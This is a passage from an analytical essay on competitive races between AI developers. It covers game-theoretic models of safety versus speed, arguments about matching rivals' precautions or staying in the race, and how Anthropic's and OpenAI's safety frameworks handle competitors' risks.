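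The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column. The exception in the model arises when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is then less likely to produce a weak winner. Enmity also raises the danger, which is a problem for firms that argue "better we than they". A manager who thinks it would be terrible for a rival to succeed, even safely, has high enmity (*e*) and will accept more risk in order to win.

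Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. With *e* at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 when its lead is 0.3, but only 0.3 when its lead is 0.15.

Each of these teams does what is best for itself rather than matching its rivals, and usually stops cutting precautions before it has none left. Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1, neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and B takes no precautions. Disaster is certain if A matches B, and also if A insists on complete safety, because B then always wins. By the model's rules, A does best with a safety level of one third. It then wins 22% of the time, and the chance that all goes well is only about 7%, compared with zero if A copies B.

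### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. In the model, dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

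One of their results is a reason not to match the least cautious firm. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off.

*Racing to Ruin* explains how an industry can move from one of the two games to the other. In its model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the further the leader has gone, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the danger is low compared with the profit from going on, each firm continues whatever the other does. Later, each would rather stop if its rival stops too. The change comes when the percentage gain in profit from further development falls below the added chance of disaster, for instance when another year would bring 5% more profit and an 8% chance of losing everything. If both firms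 see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may continue until the disaster happens.

In a second model the firms can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop. A disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. What the firms do depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

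(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs for the danger are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms race, and each expects to earn more that way than if both kept to the pace of safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, they may do either, as in the trust dilemma. In one worked case with a danger of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by holding back for a while, so a difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep it racing. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable. The leader then gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival never does, so matching the rival goes against the leader's own commercial interest.

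Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer it can hide, the more tempting this becomes. Transparency about unreleased AI models therefore helps, whereas information made things worse in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that earlier model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them. In the later model, they can watch and respond to each other for years. Real developers can too, so the later result seems the better guide for them.

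All these models assume that the disaster hurts the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the losses to society. A and B sell a program whose damage falls mostly on hospitals, so the danger to the firms themselves may be well below the lower cutoff even if the danger to patients is far above it.

### One point safer than the rival

A firm might try to avoid the race to the bottom by promising to stay slightly safer than its rival, as OpenAI has done. Suppose firms A and B both start with safeguards at 10. In every round, each underestimates the other's level by two points and aims one point above its estimate. In the first round, each believes the other is at 8 and moves to 9. Safeguards fall by one point a round and reach zero in the tenth, while each firm believes it is the more careful one.

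With accurate estimates, each firm would aim for 11, and the level would not fall. In general, if both firms make the same error,

new level = old level + margin − underestimate

so the safeguards fall whenever the firms underrate each other by more than the margin they promise. If only B makes the mistake, A's accuracy makes up for it. The firms alternate between 11 and 9 in one round and 10 each in the next, with no downward trend.

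Firms can become less cautious even if their estimates are unbiased, as long as there are several firms. Suppose A has four rivals, all at 10, and its estimate of each is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low. These errors cancel out on average. But under matching, A goes by the lowest of its four estimates, and at least one will be too low 15 times out of 16. The lowest estimate will average 8.25, so even after adding its margin of one point, A moves down to 9.25 on average. The more rivals a firm compares itself with, the more likely it is to underestimate how cautious at least one of them is.

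So a promise to stay safer than the rival is of little use unless somebody can measure both firms' safeguards. An outsider with access to both programs could do this. Until then, A should not assume a rival's safeguards are weak merely because it cannot see them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could report progress on unreleased models. To stop the slide in the example, they would also have to report on safeguards.

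Having its own standard would also protect A from its mistakes. If A refuses to go below 7, both firms fall until A reaches 7. B then settles at 6, one point below A, because it still underestimates A by two. With a third firm in the market, A's refusal may not stop B's decline, because B and C can use each other as the reference and keep falling.

### Doubts about the race to the bottom

A's managers may reply that rivals often take little notice of one another. C might have fixed its release date a year ago, and B might have dropped its filters because they annoyed customers. In that case, A's decision would not start a race, and the estimate of the harm it adds would not need to change. How much rivals respond to one another is a question of fact, and there is little direct evidence about it.

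In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Among the 338 participants analysed, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

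Neither of the study's pre-registered hypotheses was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers found the reactions to opponents only when they explored the data afterwards, so the finding needs to be replicated. The players also risked only their own winnings and were not companies with boards and lawyers. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that competitors ignore each other.

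The same experiment gives some support to the more hopeful reply that firms also copy safety. Players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent made a safe move. The commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also lends support, and GovAI adds that careful companies may attract customers, partners and staff, and may be better prepared for future regulation. If this is right, A has a reason to keep its filters visible to others. But this does not help the case for matching, because a firm that matches its least cautious rival becomes safer only when that rival does.

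The hardest objection for a cautious firm to answer is that its restraint may change nothing. Suppose that, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety is then 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. That chance stays the same if the weakest team insists on complete safety, but it falls to 60% if the second team does, because the leader then only has to stay ahead of the third.

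A leader that stays cautious can lower or raise the chance of disaster. With these three teams, the second would win and the chance of disaster would be 70%. But if the capabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, the leader's caution would leave two closely matched teams competing for first place, and the chance would rise from 70% to 95%. A firm therefore has to know its position in the race to predict what its caution will achieve. A small firm far behind the leaders cannot justify caution by the hope of changing the race, and needs another reason.

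### "What if everyone did that?"

A critic who asks this question about matching may be predicting that others will follow A. But people also ask it when they know that nobody will follow. If someone walks across newly sown grass, we object that he allows himself something he could not allow everyone, even if nobody else ever does it. Immanuel Kant gave the most famous version of this thought in 1785, writing that one should act only on a principle one could will to be a universal law. In his example, a man borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone in need did so, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's plan would fail.

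Matching has a similar defect. If A and B each match the other's precautions, any level they share satisfies the rule, from 10 down to 0. A firm can use the rule to choose a level only if some other firm has chosen its own on grounds other than matching. In practice, a matching firm relies on whichever competitor has thought least about safety.

As a general test, however, asking what would happen if everyone did the same condemns acts that are not wrong, such as becoming a dentist. If everyone did that, nobody would grow food. The answer also depends on how we describe the act, as Glover's examples showed, and it can mislead a firm whose rivals will not comply.

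A defender of matching can use the same test to argue that if every firm lowered its precautions only after another had done so, none would go first and all five would stay at 10. Universal matching does no harm if every firm complies perfectly. It does harm when a firm breaks the rule or misreads a rival, so the critic has to ask what happens when nearly every firm follows it. The philosopher Brad Hooker judges moral rules in roughly this way in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), where he imagines that about 90% of people accept them. Suppose, then, that nine firms out of ten follow the rule and the tenth drops to 2. If the rule is to match, all ten end at 2. If the rule is to keep to their own standards, the nine stay where they were, which is an improvement only if their standards were above 2.

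## The case for taking the risk in order to stay in the race

A's managers can still argue that hospitals will be safer in the long run if A stays near the front of the market, even if it has to sell its program three months before the filters are ready. This is their only remaining defence that does not treat B's release as an excuse.

Suppose A waits and most of its customers leave for good. B and C, which care less about safety, then determine how fast the industry moves. A can no longer pay the engineers who study how hacking programs go wrong, or test their ideas on a program as capable as the ones criminals use. Other firms stop copying A's precautions, because few managers imitate a failing firm. When ministers draft a law on hacking programs, they consult the firms that make the leading ones, which no longer include A. A's caution would then have protected patients for three months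 but left them worse off for years. George's colleague in Williams's story made a similar argument on a smaller scale when he warned that a keener chemist would take the post if George refused it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its main justification, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

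Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter in an interview with *TIME*. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Taken alone, the first remark is a no-difference argument and the second is close to matching. The policy's own wording is stronger than either because it names something good that Anthropic could do only by staying in the race.

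Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in a post that gave his own views, not the company's. He thinks some developers close behind the leaders would see one company's pause as an opportunity, not a warning, and he doubts that a pause would alarm anyone else. Nine months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, the company could not show whether the risk in question was low or high. A company that stopped in this "grey zone" might seem to be raising a false alarm.

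Karnofsky's other main reason is about honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared a model too dangerous for its safeguards, so its staff felt pressure to declare that the model was not. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change, came to think it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep one Anthropic would not honour. This is a good reason to change the written policy, but it does not justify the risk, because a firm can be honest about a risk it has no right to impose. A's managers therefore still need the argument about the benefits of staying in the race.

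### When the rival is a foreign state

Governments and companies use the same argument about other countries. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

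The case for staying in the race rests partly on the fear that a government might use AI that works as intended to crush its opponents or defeat its neighbours. Someone who shares this fear may accept a higher risk of accidents to prevent that. But the argument supports preserving a country's lead more than any one company's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped, the country would lose at most the few months by which that company led the next.

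The argument also does not justify relaxing every precaution. A foreign state that can steal a model does not need to win the race, so a company that neglects security to go faster may end up giving its rival the model. Anthropic's February policy fits the argument poorly here, since it changed protection against theft by states from the company's own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. The delay Anthropic announced in November fits better, because one of its two main purposes was to protect the next model from theft.

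The other side can also reason this way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Two governments that reason this way are in one of the two games described earlier.

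Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a different order of steps. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the danger very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so winning the race would not give anyone enough time. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has other ways to manage the threat.

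### Four conditions and a break-even

Under matching, A may drop its filters because B has dropped them, whether or not anyone benefits. Someone who argues from staying in the race needs B's conduct only as a fact about what would happen in A's absence. The permission comes from the good that A does by taking part, and it lapses if A does none. That good depends on four conditions:

1. The rivals' risk would not fall if A stopped.
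2. A's presence lowers the total risk.
3. A has no safer way of taking part that would work as well.
4. A would notice if one of these ceased to be true, and would then stop.

The first two can be put into numbers. Suppose A's rivals together have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once if A stays out. If A takes part, it adds an independent risk of 3% and makes the rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 21%. Without any good influence from A, the total risk is then 1 − 0.79 × 0.97, or 23.4%.

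Now let *r* be the rivals' risk after A's research, example and advice have had their effect. The total is no worse than without A if

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − 0.03) ≤ 0.20

so *r* can be at most about 17.5%. A's influence has to remove 3.5 of the rivals' 21 percentage points, or a sixth of their risk. The first of those points only repairs the harm that A did by making them hurry. In general, if the rivals' risk without A is *R* and A's own risk is *a*, the break-even is

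*r* = (*R* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

A more dangerous firm needs much more influence.

| A's own risk | Rivals' risk must fall from 21% to | Share of their risk that A must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 9% |
| 3% | 17.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 47% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 72% |
| 20% | 0% | all of it |

If B is A's only rival and A becomes as dangerous as B would be alone, A can keep the total risk from rising only by making B perfectly safe. The argument for staying in the race therefore almost rules out matching a rival's risk in this case.

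A also takes its risk now and gets its influence later, if at all. If its managers see an even chance of having no influence, success would have to bring the rivals' risk down to about 14% for A to break even on average. The required level is lower if A is wrong about the first condition. For example, if A's withdrawal would calm the race enough to bring the rivals' risk down to 15%, A's influence would have to bring it down to 12.4%.

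### Whether the argument meets the own-standard principle

A firm can have a case for taking the risk to stay in the race, because the principle lets it weigh benefits. Firm A might adopt the standard "we take part only if the people we expose are safer with us than without us". This standard stays the same when its competitor B drops its filters, and however reckless B is, A fails the standard if it has too little influence to make those people safer.

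But the risk that A may impose under this standard still depends on B. Suppose A never makes its rivals hurry, and its influence always removes a tenth of their risk. When they pose a 20% risk, A may add up to 2.4%. When they pose 50%, it may add 9.1%, and when they pose 80%, it may add 28.6%. A's precautions can therefore get worse as its rivals' do, even though its managers apply the same standard every time. If A wants a standard that is really its own, it also needs a ceiling on the risk from its own program that stays fixed however much it reduces its rivals' risk.

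A ceiling matters to the dialysis patient too. At the break-even point, A's departure would not help her, but she faces a 20% chance of catastrophe either way, which is far more than anyone should have to accept.

### Would rivals slow down?

Anthropic has held back alone before. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said that it began training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and serious competition began. The episode suggests that one firm's restraint doesn't stop the others, although rivals could hardly have responded to restraint they didn't know about.

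Rivals did know about the delay of November 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published a statement within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A limit on future systems barely constrains OpenAI today, and the statement is not evidence that OpenAI slowed its own work in response. In September, OpenAI had also followed Anthropic in promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company. So far, there is better evidence that rivals copy promises and procedures than that they slow down when a competitor does.

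One firm's delay may also be too small to matter. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company kept doing research during it. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, Karnofsky has a point that pausing alone has limited value, but Anthropic probably also lost little ground in the race. A's managers would have to explain why a similar delay would ruin their firm.

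### Does a careful firm lower the total?

The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is the spread of safety frameworks. Williams and Freund say that it was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A small research institute with no model of its own probably would not have had the same effect so quickly.

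Amodei describes how such influence works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about how much it matters to recruits.

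Neither kind of evidence shows that the rivals' risk has fallen by a sixth, or by any particular amount. A company can publish a framework and ignore it. Influence can also increase rivals' risk. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the risk reports that Anthropic added.

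A new competitor also speeds up the race, which weighs against joining it. Amodei admits that there is "a real tension", since a leading company has more influence but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The testing organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

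OpenAI is the clearest example of an entrant that sped up the race, though its founders had also hoped to be the careful ones. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later made public in a lawsuit between them, that if AI was going to happen anyway it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Seven years later, ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers, who reportedly declared a "code red" and hurried out products of their own. In terms of the break-even, OpenAI's arrival plainly increased its rivals' haste. It is much harder to say whether its safety work has since made up for that, and nobody has measured it.

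### Is there a safer way to take part?

A's managers have compared selling without filters with leaving the market, but they could also wait three months and accept a smaller market share. Suppose A would then add only 1% of risk, and its weaker influence would reduce the rivals' risk to 18.5%. The total risk would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.815, or 19.3%. That is lower than the 20% total if A leaves, or if A races at 3% and leaves the total unchanged. To justify racing, A would have to show that racing would reduce the rivals' risk below about 16.8%.

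Amodei makes two concessions that support the slower course. He says in a footnote that his "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. In September, according to the Indian Express, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, a company a few months behind could still do much useful safety research. It might miss dangers that appear only in the newest models. That is the best reason to stay close to the front, but it is not a reason to be first.

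Williams and Freund think that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals. Without falling far behind, it could have guaranteed a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, for example, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced the delay doesn't settle how much caution costs a firm. WPXI reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy them at the close for reasons unrelated to the delay.

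### Would the firm notice?

Anthropic is supposed to discover for itself when its presence stops helping, but Mowshowitz has found no account of how it would. The grey zone that Karnofsky describes makes this harder. If nine months of work could not settle whether one risk from one model was high, a company may never get a clear signal that its whole strategy has failed.

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's judgement. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date for training its next model, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress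 and decides what to leave out of its reports.

Evaluators embedded in the company should help, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Mowshowitz says that companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Even with full access to Anthropic, an evaluator could not tell whether the company's influence had brought its rivals from 21% to 17.5% unless somebody also looked inside the rivals.

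### Objections from critics

One objection is that every firm can make the same argument. Altman said something like it about Google in 2015. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was not realistic. Defenders can reply that a liar's use of an argument doesn't make it false, and that outsiders can compare the firms' records to see which is safer.

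The objection holds even if every firm is telling the truth. Suppose there are only two developers, and either would pose a 20% risk if it were alone. When both are present, each makes the other safer, so each poses only a 10% risk and the total is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Each firm can correctly say that its departure would raise the danger from 19% to 20%, but if both left, the danger would be zero. So the argument shows at most that a firm should not stop alone. A firm that relies on it should want a joint stop, or at least binding rules for everyone.

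Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic believes no company can be safe alone, it should press harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. The legislation Amodei proposed in November partly addresses this criticism. Mowshowitz would still like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it, since his other reasons for continuing (the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe) would still apply.

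Critics also point out that the firm judging whether the risk is justified benefits from taking it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares based on an enormous expected market, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic can fairly answer that it has given up revenue for safety, for instance by holding back Mythos, and has asked for laws that would bind it. These are signs of sincerity, but a sincere person may still overrate his own importance, and A's managers could easily be wrong by the few percentage points that determine whether the risk breaks even. Lifland would let the government block dangerous training and releases. He expects "many huge problems" with that power but prefers it to trusting companies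 to weigh their own risks against the public's benefit.

The objection that worries me most is that a firm which keeps pace with incautious rivals is no longer the cautious one. Defenders can reply that firms moving at the same speed may still differ in other ways. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. That is a real difference, but it shrinks with each precaution A gives up to keep pace. If A sells without filters, it raises its own risk and needs more influence to offset that risk. It also has less influence, because C can no longer see a successful firm that uses filters.

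### Rotblat's stopping condition

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, faced the national version of this choice during the Second World War. He had seen in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and did not want to build one. But he feared German scientists would build one, and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the American and British bomb project at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

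In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls that it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He no longer had a reason to work on the project, so he asked to leave, and he left that December. People usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat could act on his condition because it was about a fact outside the project, whether Germany was likely to get the bomb, and not about whether the people doing the work still thought it worthwhile. Even so, he got the news late. In 1942, before he arrived in Los Alamos, Germany had given up any serious attempt to build a bomb in time for the war, and the Allies spent two more years racing an opponent that had largely dropped out. A firm that races because of a rival needs somebody whose job is to find out what the rival is doing.

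Rotblat also had to resist new reasons for working on the bomb. In March 1944, he recalls, the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, remarked at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked, and he did not replace Germany with the Soviet Union as his reason for continuing. Similarly, A's managers might say in January that they must keep up with B, and in June, when B has restored its filters, that they must keep up with C.

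Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says that all of these scientists had scruples, but that most of the scientists on the project did not and were content to leave the decision to someone else. An engineer at A could have any of these motives and could also own shares in the company.

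His colleagues could not easily follow his example either. The security officers suspected him of being a spy, and he had to agree not to discuss his reasons with anyone at the laboratory. He said instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. The project went on without him and tested its first bomb the following July. If A hopes its withdrawal will influence anyone, it has to be free to say why.

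Amodei promised to stop if safe AI proved impossible, which is a condition about the technology, whereas Rotblat's condition was about the opponent and could be met even if the bomb worked perfectly. A company that says it must race because less careful developers would otherwise lead also needs a condition about those developers. It should be able to say which developers it means, what they would have to do before the company would slow down, and who would tell it that they had done so.

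## How AI companies' safety policies deal with rivals' risks

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

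Under this promise, OpenAI would respond to a rival's lead by leaving the race rather than hurrying. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster becomes less likely when the runner-up withdraws. But the promise applied only if OpenAI judged the leader careful enough to deserve its help, so it did nothing about careless rivals. OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not include it.

Later clauses mostly deal with careless rivals, and most let the company lower its own safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and GovAI found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared their own risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic adopted a broad clause of this kind in October 2024, followed by Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025 and OpenAI in April.

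### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only in consultation with government authorities. Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless the actor was stopped, in a situation where AI could help to stop it.

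A defender of the own-standard principle could accept this exception. Anthropic would be taking the extra risk because its AI could prevent a worse harm, not merely because another developer was reckless.

The October 2024 clause was much wider. It relied on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. It reasoned that its models would then add only a small risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and work to persuade the US government to regulate.

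Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before acting or show that its AI would help to defend anyone. The clause also didn't stop Anthropic from going below its rival's level. It applied even if the rival was only "on track to imminently pass" the threshold. If two companies were both about to finish a dangerous program, each could have cited the other's plans as a reason to drop its filters. The clause stayed in the policy until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026.

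### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two lists, where the old policy had a single set of promises. The first list contains the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic describes the old policy as a promise to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of other developers. That description leaves out the 2024 clause, which let Anthropic take other developers into account.

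Anthropic's plans for itself differ most from its recommendations for the industry when systems are more dangerous. One threshold concerns AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For such AI, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present "ASL-3" measures, which include security controls against theft and programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. For the industry, it recommends a standard that is harder to meet, under which every developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require security at about the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale.

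Anthropic may not fall below the commitments on the first list because a rival is careless. For weapons that are already known, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures, and it also expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation. A reckless rival can raise the recommended level of security, because that level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to credible safety rules. If a state-backed developer stayed outside such rules, Anthropic would recommend stronger security.

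An appendix adds several commitments that depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would then delay development and release until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A lead in hacking ability alone would not trigger this commitment.

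Suppose company A has a highly capable model, is six months ahead of company B, and needs nine months to make the model safe. The commitment obliges A to wait for roughly the first six months. When B catches up, the commitment lapses, and A may release its model even though it is still three months short of A's own safety standard.

The appendix also covers competitors with strong protections of their own. Anthropic says it aims to follow its industry recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. This conditional promise to be more careful could help firms in a trust dilemma. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

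In cases that the appendix does not cover, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In April, it added a clearer statement that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A firm always has that freedom, so the statement adds no obligation, but it prevents managers from claiming that the policy requires them to keep up with rivals.

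### What Anthropic must publish when it relies on marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to say in the report if it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, paraphrases the excuse for such a model as "you should see the other guy". Anthropic can still make this excuse under the promise, but may not use it to hide how dangerous the model is. Under the same promise, a developer at 80% in the earlier example would have to report the 80% as well as the 3.2 percentage points it adds.

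Further duties apply if Anthropic judges that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then explain

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors,
- how the comparison affected its assessment,
- what good it expects from keeping its models available or making them more capable, and
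- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps to choose its directors, must explicitly approve the report too. This rule limits the authority of the chief executive and the officer, but the officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so would probably decide whether the role was "major".

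Anthropic does not publish a full Risk Report with every release, so a comparison with rivals could influence a release months before the next report. It must publish a separate risk analysis for a significantly more capable model, but the rule on board and trust approval refers to the Risk Report, not to that analysis.

Anthropic may therefore still proceed because of what its rivals do, but it has to say so and obtain more signatures. Williams and Freund think the company can use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable. They also note that Anthropic describes its detailed safety goals as "no hard commitments".

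### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about rivals. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a short section, 4.3, headed "Marginal risk". The framework distinguishes High capability, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

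1. It can "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. OpenAI may not lower its safeguards based only on a forecast about a rival, and it may not lower them all the way to the rival's level.

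If A had adopted this section, its managers would fail the first condition while they were only 64% sure that B's program was equally capable and unguarded. If they later became certain, removing A's filters would raise the expected number of successful attacks from eight to ten, and they would have to decide whether that increase was "meaningful". They could not sell the program without any safeguards, because A must stay more protective than B, which has none. But a very weak filter might satisfy the fourth condition.

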